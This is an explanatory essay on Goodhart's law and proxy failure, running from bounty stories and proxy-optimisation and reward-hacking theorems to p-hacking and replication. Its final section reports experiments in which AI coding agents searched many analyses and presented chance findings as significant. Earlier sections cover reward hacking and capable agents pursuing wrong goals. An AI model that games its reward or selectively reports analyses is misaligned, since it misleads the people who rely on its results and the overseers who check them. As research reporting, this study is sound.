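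The arrhythmia trial shows that this can happen even when the measure is a heartbeat, which is much closer to a patient's survival than a protein is. A drug that acts on a protein must also change the cell, the organ and finally the course of the disease, and the expected effect may fail at any of these steps. How much this matters depends on how often such drugs help patients, compared with drugs that researchers find in other ways.

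### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure needs at least two parties, one who uses the measure and another who wants something else. Sometimes the second party already has a reason to score well. Garrabrant's example is aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height. In other cases, the people using the measure create the reason by paying for a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

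The cobra story is poorly documented. In The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), the Indian economist Bibek Debroy writes that he has seen nothing to suggest it happened. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour to the Madras Presidency, which began paying for dead snakes in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 to 425,057 within a year, and the government cut the reward. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, without citing a single case. When the same government asked naturalists ten years later, they called breeding for the reward "highly improbable". The society, which rescues snakes and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", found no record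 of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

A similar scheme in Hanoi is better documented. In 1902 the French authorities feared that rats would spread bubonic plague, and brown rats had moved into the new sewers under the French quarter. Sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike. The city then offered the public a few cents per rat and accepted the tail as proof, because officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall.

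The historian Michael Vann discovered the episode by chance in a French archive. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the file contained about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed each day from April to July 1902, with no explanation. The totals began in the hundreds, rose to more than 20,000 on one day and eventually fell to zero. Vann pieced together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that after about three months officials discovered tailless rats running around just outside the city. They then found villages where people farmed rats for their tails, and later a black market that supplied the city from all over northern Vietnam.

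The causal diagram has two ways to earn the reward:

- hunting → tails, and hunting → fewer rats
- farming → tails, and farming → more rats

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) generalise from cases like this in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In a complex system, some actions raise only the measure, some serve only the target and some do both. Rewarding the measure draws effort towards whatever raises it most easily, which often does nothing for the target. Usually this just wastes effort that could have gone to the target, but in Hanoi the effort worked directly against the target.

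Some popular details are less certain. John and colleagues write that the rat population surged when the programme ended and people released their worthless animals, and The Week also reports that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with. In the two interviews, Vann mentions neither a mass release nor a count of living rats, and the forms he found record only deaths. It is also unclear whose work the forms record. The Week attributes the huge daily totals to professional rat-catchers and says the public bounty came afterwards, whereas Vann connects the totals with the bounty. His account supports the claims about farming and smuggling, but it doesn't show what share of the tails came from farms.

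Adversarial failure depends on people knowing about the measure and gaining from it. If Hanoi had counted rat tails without paying for them, nobody would have had a reason to farm rats. Keeping the measure secret would also have prevented the farming, but then the bounty would not have encouraged anyone to kill rats. Secrecy would not have changed the outcome of the arrhythmia trial.

Garrabrant thinks adversarial failure is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. But gaming played little part in the British episode, which looks more like causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's wider sense.

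### Error, outside change and fraud

Measures can also mislead for reasons unrelated to optimisation, such as random measurement error. If clerks in Hanoi had overcounted tails as often as they undercounted them, most of their errors would have cancelled out over the season. Such errors lead to regressional failure only if somebody selects for high counts, for instance by rewarding the district with the highest weekly count.

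Distribution shift occurs when people use a measure under conditions different from those in which they checked it. The cause can be external. If the oil shock would have upset the British money equations even without any central bank relying on them, their breakdown was not proxy failure. John and colleagues add that optimisation makes damaging shifts more likely. Chance changes will sometimes stop a measure from tracking its target, but people trying to raise the measure actively look for situations in which this happens.

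In plain fraud, the reported number is false. Friends of Snakes Society notes that some officials in India's wildlife bounty schemes falsified records or paid inflated claims, so there were fewer dead animals than the books showed. A recount would have exposed them. In Hanoi, a recount would have found nothing wrong, because the rat tails were real but no longer showed that rats had been killed. The taxonomy doesn't separate fraud from proxy failure. Garrabrant's basketball players are lying, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who changes the grades as a case of causal failure. The distinction is still useful in practice, because better auditing can stop fraud but not proxy failure.

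Several mechanisms can also be at work in one case. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that cobra effects usually operate through causal failure, and this fits Hanoi. The failure there was adversarial because the farmers had their own aims, and also causal because they produced tails without reducing the number of rats.

Even honest hunting might not have solved the problem. According to The Week, professional catchers were killing 10,000 rats a day by June 1902, and rats were still everywhere. A pair breeds about five times a year and has seven to 14 young each time, so it can produce 35 to 70 young a year. The number of kills was high partly because there were many rats to kill. Closing the rat farms would have made the tail count a good measure of kills again, but kills would still have been a poor measure of how many rats were left.

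## Theorems on when optimising a proxy must do harm

The officials in Hanoi cared about plague and presumably about public money, but the bounty depended only on rat tails. A proxy can leave out things that matter even if nobody cheats and every measurement is exact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising such a proxy must do harm. Their model was meant for AI systems, but it also fits anyone who pursues only some of the things they value. It contains no measurement error, so it excludes the heavy-tailed errors that can ruin a strict selection.

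In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that people value. In the paper's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. More of any feature is better, but each increase uses up limited resources, and each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall. The true value of a state depends on all the features, but the proxy depends only on some of them, in this case revenue and engagement, because the others are harder to measure.

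Anyone who optimises the proxy fully will drive every unmentioned feature to its minimum. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can go, but an unmentioned feature such as diversity is still above its minimum.
2. Reducing diversity a little frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on advertising raises the proxy.
4. So the proxy was not as high as it could go after all.

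In the example, true value is the sum of the four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each feature, for a true value of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a true value of about 14.1.

However, losing a feature that the proxy omits is sometimes best. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a case with two features, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, optimising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5. This is also the best possible state, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much value.

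The model also assumes that an optimiser can trade any feature for any other. In practice, many valued features improve together. People who exercise only to lower their blood pressure will probably become fitter and sleep better too. A drug lowers blood pressure without any exercise, so it doesn't bring those other benefits. The assumption becomes more realistic as the optimiser gains more options.

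### When leaving things out does harm

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can be negative. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table follows an optimiser that starts from (3, 3) and reduces beauty only when the constraint requires it.

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
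|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, and true value rises almost to its maximum of 6.64. But each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. True value ends at 4.25, below the 6 it started at.

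Starting from (2, 2), which is worth 4, the optimiser reaches the same final state and gains 0.25. Stopping at (4, 2), which is worth 6, would have been much better, but full optimisation was still better than doing nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition intended to guarantee harm, which Neth calls *Compactness*. It concerns the set of states that resources allow and whose true value is at least some chosen level, ignoring the features' minimums. Whatever level is chosen, this set must include its boundary and be limited in every direction. Anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction must then either run out of resources or push true value below the chosen level. The condition typically holds when each extra unit of a feature adds less value, or uses more resources, than the last.

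If Compactness holds and some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy pushes true value below any given level. In Neth's example, which satisfies Compactness, happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the optimiser sacrifices. If beauty could fall to −100, the final state would therefore be worth about −96.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak to explain proxy failure. It holds whether the optimiser starts from (3, 3) or (2, 2), but only starting from (3, 3) leads to a loss. Beauty cannot fall below zero, and this limit prevents a loss from (2, 2).

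He also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that keeps all states in the same order. Optimising happiness still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). But every state is now worth more than 0, so the set of feasible states worth at least 0 goes on forever towards less beauty, and Compactness fails.

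Neth suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every state with the highest possible true value has more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy doesn't mention. Full optimisation of the proxy drives all of those features to their minimums, so it can't produce a best state. The example meets this condition for both starting points, because the best state has 3.32 of each feature. Minimal Balance therefore guarantees only that the optimiser misses the best state, and the result may still be better than the starting point.

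*Actual Balance* requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. The best possible state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the starting point is (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails when it is (2, 2), which is worth 4. Whenever Actual Balance holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

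Actual Balance gives the right answer in both cases, but it comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. We can know that it holds only if we already know that no gain in the measured features could make up for losing the unmeasured one. Neth argues that this is often plausible because the actual world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems reasonable for a society that already has a fair amount of both happiness and beauty, but less so for one that is very short of the thing it measures.

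These results all describe the state an optimiser approaches if it never stops, but they don't show how soon the losses begin. The model doesn't assume any particular route to that state, so true value may rise for a long time or fall from the first step.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a function faces a dilemma, because a function that captured everything we value would be too complicated to write down, and any we could write down is a proxy that will eventually fail. He says this applies to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism. He accepts that a proxy may be fine if one doesn't optimise too hard, so the dilemma affects people who maximise a fixed proxy without limit more than people who use one to make a few improvements.

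Some decision theorists would reply that a rational person doesn't need to write down a function, because anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if maximising one. One such axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Neth answers that meeting the axioms guarantees only consistency, since an AI system whose preferences favoured killing everyone could also meet them.

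Another option is to change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained by spending a little more of the limited resources on it. At each step, their proxy includes the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds all the others constant. Resources then move from the least sensitive features to the most sensitive, and the world converges to the best possible state.

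Neth points out that this requires people to be able to measure any feature, since different features become important at different times, and to know how true value changes, since they can't calculate sensitivities otherwise. Anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other features constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them. The proof also relies on Compactness. Neth still thinks that changing proxies or using several at once can help, though all of them may miss the same unmeasurable feature. Scientists who replace a test that no longer separates good theories from bad ones run the same risk.

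### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

One might instead look for a proxy that is safe however hard it is optimised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The reward is a number used as a proxy for what the designers want, which the paper calls the true reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is *unhackable*.

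For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy score falls, at least one fewer counted room is clean, and cleaning the kitchen can make up for only one room, so the total number of clean rooms can't rise.

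The second proxy stops being safe when the robot can act at random. Suppose that under one policy the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, and under another it cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has a higher proxy reward (0.5 against 0) but a lower true reward (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. They prove that if the available policies include all small variations on at least one policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because this smaller set still includes all small variations on at least one policy.

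*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains simply why the definition is so restrictive. At any policy, one direction of change raises the true reward fastest, and one raises the proxy fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in this proof. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the result fails when all the points lie on one line.

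The same paper extends the argument to world models, which agents use to predict the consequences of their actions. If the set of policies is large enough, any model that makes an error in ranking them will rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it predicts the same value for every policy. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which an agent can avoid a looser form of this problem. Engineers have a similar problem when they compare designs with approximate physical models, but most of the bridges they build are sound. We therefore learn little about how well a model works in practice from knowing that it reverses the order of some pair.

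Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and stressing that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to stop climate change, but under the definition, the proxy's failure to reward that policy still counts as a flaw. The theorem shows only that a harmful switch between policies exists. It doesn't show that an optimiser will make that switch, either in the long run or after a particular amount of optimisation.

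*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, based on a starting policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the starting policy does. This is the same comparison as in Actual Balance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee under this definition for the proxies it repairs.

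### Stopping in time

If nearly every proxy can fail, one option is to stop optimising before it does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true reward often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, and derives a rule for when to stop. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward rises fastest in one fixed direction within this solid, so the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

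Imagine the solid as the floor of a room that is much longer from west to east than from north to south. The proxy rises fastest towards the north-east and the true reward rises fastest 10 degrees west of north, so the angle between the two directions is 55 degrees. Someone who starts in the middle and follows the proxy walks north-east, and every metre adds 0.57 to the true reward. At the north wall they can no longer go north, but walking east along the wall still raises the proxy. Every metre now takes 0.17 off the true reward, until they reach the corner.

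The stopping rule uses the rate at which the proxy rises per unit of distance. Suppose that the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's. If the walker turns away from the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction may be up to θ degrees away on the other side, so the true reward may be falling once the walker's turn and θ add up to more than 90 degrees. The sum exceeds 90 degrees when the proxy is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. Along the wall, the proxy rises at 71 per cent of that rate. If θ is 55 degrees, sin θ is 0.82, so the walker should stop. If θ were 30 degrees, sin θ would be 0.5 and walking on would be safe.

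This theorem covers a finite amount of optimisation and doesn't require measuring the true reward along the way, but it does require a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the data used to build the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids and tree-shaped mazes, with randomly chosen pairs of true and proxy rewards. Pushing the optimisation further eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule, given the correct angle, prevented all of these drops. But it also stopped many runs in which the true reward would have kept rising, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly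 where avoiding a drop is essential.

Neth considers a simpler rule, which is to stop when true value starts to fall, look for a better proxy and try again. People would only have to know whether true value is rising or falling. From (3, 3), they would stop soon after happiness reached 3.58, when beauty began to fall faster than happiness rose. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true value may fall immediately, but it limits the damage.

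He finds this plausible for public policy, and for AI as long as the system lets people switch it off. But if true value depends on things nobody can measure, people may not notice it falling, or may notice too late because the effects are delayed. They may also blame the proxy for harm caused by a natural disaster, or overlook the harm it does while something unrelated is making life better.

### Capable agents and limited ones

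A designer could also try to make the proxy so detailed that even a very capable agent could optimise it safely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information this would take. In its model, the designer chooses a proxy that scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and cannot change it later. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

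They define catastrophe by comparing an agent that acts at random with one that competently pursues a random goal. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal is dangerous in this model because it is competent, and it may rearrange the whole world to achieve that goal, leaving almost nothing of value. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

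To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D / p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that particular outcome. D depends on the threshold, q, and on ε, a small number based on the value that results from pursuing a random goal:

D = q log₂(q/ε) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

D is roughly proportional to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The formula divides by p because any given outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. If q is 0.5, ε is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That is a lot to say about one's preferences, though people store far more on a phone. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues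 suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities in the formula.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. But someone who learns that we don't want one city to lose power can guess that we feel the same about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the amount of information required may still be enormous, because when one outcome is impossible, similar ones tend to be too. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work, along with the question of whether a designer could avoid catastrophe by updating the proxy as the agent learns. The theorem describes an agent that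 optimises completely, so it doesn't show how capable an agent must be before it becomes dangerous.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent is penalised for moving away from the harmless policies that someone with no information would choose. Then, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some degree of optimisation pressure will give a better expected result than those policies do. The only condition is that some of the harmless policies may turn out better than others. A little information is enough to favour the better ones, and the penalty keeps the agent from straying far from the harmless policies. The theorem gives the designer no way to find the right proxy or amount of pressure, and the improvement could be very small.

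## When evidence becomes the target: choosing hypotheses by their results

Scientists use evidence as a proxy for truth, and that evidence is often a number calculated from data. An *effect size* is the size of a difference or the strength of a relation, a *fit statistic* measures how closely a model matches the observations, and a *p-value* measures how surprising the data would be if chance alone had produced them. All three depend partly on luck, such as which people took part in a study, so choosing the hypotheses with the best numbers leads to regressional failure.

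A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one obtained. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one test in 20 gives a significant result by chance, which is called a *false positive*.

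Suppose someone runs 20 independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Half the time, the lowest of the 20 p-values will be below 0.034. This is the *look-elsewhere effect*: the more places someone looks for a striking result, the more likely they are to find one by chance. If readers hear only about the significant results, it makes no difference whether one laboratory runs all 20 tests or 20 laboratories run one each, so false positives can mislead readers even when every researcher has behaved properly.

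The chance that a significant result is right depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and on the *power* of the tests, so it is not fixed at 95 per cent. Power is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 50 per cent.

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
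| Significant | 50 | 45 |
| Not significant | 50 | 855 |

Only 50 of the 95 significant results, or 53 per cent, are right. That is still much better than the 10 per cent of hypotheses that were true to begin with. If half the hypotheses had been true, 91 per cent of the significant results would have been right, with the same threshold and power. Readers should therefore trust a significant result much more when the hypothesis was plausible beforehand than when it was unlikely.

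### Choosing among analyses

These examples assume that each researcher plans one test and carries it out. In practice, researchers also decide when to stop collecting data, which observations to leave out, which groups to compare and what to control for. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found cut-offs for "too fast" reaction times of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the best result.

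To show where this can lead, they played songs to students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first experiment, 30 students heard either a children's song or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the children's song reported feeling older (p = 0.033). In the second, 20 students heard either the instrumental piece or the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). These were actual ages, calculated from dates of birth, so the song could not have caused the difference.

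Every number in the first version of the report was genuine, but the report left out some of what the researchers had done. The second experiment actually had 34 participants, some of whom had listened to the children's song. The researchers had analysed the data after roughly every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked ten other questions, including how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.33).

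They also simulated experiments with no real effect, drawing 15,000 samples for each situation, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p below 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people to each group of 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
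| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Checking the data more often produces more false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one more person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 people will find a nonexistent effect 22 per cent of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of the behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. The 60.7 per cent figure applies to someone who uses all four freedoms, studies an effect that doesn't exist and reports any significant result, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are false.

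*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting only that one. Some people do it knowingly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the case of the food researcher Brian Wansink, who resigned after investigators found that data had often been sliced and reanalysed until an effect appeared. Journals retracted 18 papers. But Simmons and colleagues think that most researchers try to be honest, and that p-hacking usually happens when the right choice is ambiguous and the researchers want a significant result. They can then easily convince themselves that the analysis that produced one was the right one.

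A researcher can raise her false-positive rate even if she runs only one test and hides nothing. Suppose she looks at her data, sees a bigger difference among men than among women, and tests the effect in men only. If the difference had been bigger among women, she would have tested women. A chance difference in either group could therefore produce a false positive, which makes her false-positive rate nearly 10 per cent. Gelman and Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

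Searching through analyses is riskier than searching through hypotheses. Many hypotheses usually include some true ones, which is why selection raised the share of true hypotheses from 10 to 53 per cent in the example above. But the choice of analysis doesn't affect whether a hypothesis is true. Trying more analyses may turn up a more sensitive test, but otherwise it only adds chances to get a significant result by luck. If everyone in the example used all four freedoms, the 900 false hypotheses would produce about 546 significant results instead of 45. Even if all 100 true hypotheses also passed, only about 15 per cent of the significant results would be right, slightly more than the 10 per cent expected from picking hypotheses at random.

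### When others repeat the work

Researchers can check how often published results hold up by repeating the studies with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published its attempt to replicate 100 psychology studies. The New York Times (2026) reports that 39 per cent of the results matched the originals, and that fewer than half of the 50 cancer-biology experiments in a later project held up.

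A much broader project, SCORE, published its results in April 2026. It had funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers the part of SCORE that repeated earlier work. The teams tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

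With each paper counted once, 49.3 per cent replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. About 10 per cent gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5 to 63.1 per cent, but chance could explain the differences.

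The example with 1,000 hypotheses produces similar figures without any p-hacking. Perfect replications would confirm 53 per cent of its significant results, and the effects would shrink too. At 50 per cent power, a study of a real effect reaches significance only when its estimate is at least as large as the true effect, so the significant estimates are about 40 per cent too high on average. Including the false positives, which have no real effect behind them, the average effect in replications would be about 40 per cent of the one first reported, as it was in SCORE. Other combinations of power, true hypotheses and p-hacking would fit equally well. The replication record therefore shows that significant results overstate the evidence by a lot, but not how much of this comes from choosing among analyses and how much from publishing mainly significant results, which made up 89.6 per cent of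 all claims in a subsample of 200 SCORE papers.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, either. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour showed people pictures of President Obama, a team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president, and may choose wrongly. The SCORE teams also attempted only studies for which they had the resources and willing researchers, so the 164 papers are not a random sample. And the success rate depends on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across 13 definitions.

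### Theories made to fit the data

Scientists also adjust theories to fit data they already have. This is *accommodation*; in *prediction*, they propose the theory before the data are known. Many social scientists distrust accommodation, especially when researchers present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had held it all along. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

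Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters if the theory or the data came first. One argument that it doesn't is that the logical relation between them is the same either way. A theory that implies a planet's observed orbit still implies it if the theory's author had already seen the orbit. Both sides can cite historical examples. Mendeleev predicted chemical elements before anyone had found them, whereas Planck found his law of radiation by fitting existing measurements.

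The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that prediction matters because it is evidence about the method behind a theory. Suppose two people each have a rule that gives the right result for every football match last season, but one wrote the rule before the season and the other wrote it afterwards. We would trust the first person more about next season, because their rule's success would be hard to explain unless they knew something about football. The second person could have fitted a rule to the results without knowing anything about the game.

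Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, accepts this argument but thinks it leaves out an opposing effect. His model uses the equation behind the optimizer's curse, in which an idea's measured quality is its true quality plus a random error. A researcher who theorises before seeing any measurements picks an idea blindly, so the later estimate of its quality is unbiased. A researcher who sees the measurements before theorising picks the idea with the highest measured quality and writes a theory for it. That estimate is inflated, but the idea is better on average than one picked blindly.

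Theorising first may not even avoid the bias. If researchers publish every idea with a theory they wrote in advance, but readers focus only on the one with the strongest result, those readers end up with the same idea they would have got if somebody had searched the data for it. Chen notes that Carl Hempel and others had found similar cases in which the order of theory and data makes no difference.

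The order matters once some theories are better than others. In Chen's main example, half the theories are good and narrow 100 ideas down to the best two, while the rest can't rule out any. An idea gets published if its measured quality is above 2. The data are very noisy, since true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the error. If researchers must choose an idea before looking at the data, a bad theory seldom yields a publishable one, and about 85 per cent of published ideas come from good theories. If they may look first, a bad theory nearly always yields one, because the researcher can choose from all 100 ideas. The share of published ideas that come from good theories then drops to just over a quarter, and the average true quality of published ideas falls by 30 per cent.

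Chen calls this weeding-out of bad theories Darwinian Learning, and the improvement from seeing the data Statistical Learning. Looking at the data first is better when Statistical Learning has the larger effect. In his example, this happens if good theories can rule out fewer than the worst 75 per cent of ideas, instead of 98 per cent. It also happens if the data are less noisy, so that the measured qualities vary more than about 1.75 times as much as the errors. For strategies that try to beat the stock market, he cites estimates of about 3 for this ratio.

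His evidence comes from an earlier study with Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, which compared trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers with strategies that a computer had found by searching past data. The peer-reviewed strategies earned no higher returns after publication. Chen infers that good theories are rare in this field, so giving up the weeding-out would lose little. He argues that economists who want the best ideas should not follow analysis plans written in advance.

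The comparison supports him only in part. It shows that searching extensively through past returns can find strategies that keep working, though less well than those returns suggest. But researchers could also look at past returns before writing the theories in the peer-reviewed papers. If many did, the study compared two kinds of searching and has little bearing on theories written in advance. Chen also claims that economic theories are all about equally good because economics is a mature field. This argument is weak because theories can share a style without being equally accurate.

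The conclusion may not apply to other fields either. Chen assumes that new data will eventually test every idea. The stock market supplies such data every day, but in psychology someone has to run another experiment, and often nobody does. His model also rewards finding a good idea more than knowing how good it is. That may be enough for an investor choosing one of several strategies, but a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs an accurate estimate of the benefit.

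### AI systems as data analysts

AI coding agents, which write and run their own code, have made it much cheaper to try many analyses. In an experiment described in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and then chose one to report. An analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The clearest test of whether such agents look for significance comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and food insecurity, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents to explore the data and supply a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. The agents could choose the outcome,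 the participants to include and the exact model. With only one test, planned in advance, about 5 per cent of the datasets would have given a significant result.

| Model | Datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would give a significant result only 60 per cent of the time, so Luna must have used its other choices as well. The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's finished programs on fresh data with no effects, the programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time, about as often as they should. The fault lay in how the agent had chosen the analysis, so nobody could have found it by checking the code.

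The same habit does less harm when the programme has a real effect. In another version of the simulation, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, which also affected hours, earnings and training. Luna then reported an outcome that the programme had affected in 87 of 99 datasets. When the rise was 9.6 points, Luna did so in 98 of 99.

The agents disclosed that they had searched. Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always adjusted their significant results for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. But they never gave the adjusted p-value as their main finding, and they seldom put it at the start of the written report. The experiment doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because the request for a compelling finding pushed them towards significance and there were no human analysts for comparison.

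How much an agent searches also depends on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the most statistically compelling result. They repeated the task on thousands of random subsets of the data. Luna reported its original analysis nearly twice as often when that analysis was significant as it did overall. Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency. On the full data, it declined to lead with the lowest p-value, saying that choosing from "about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data made no real difference.

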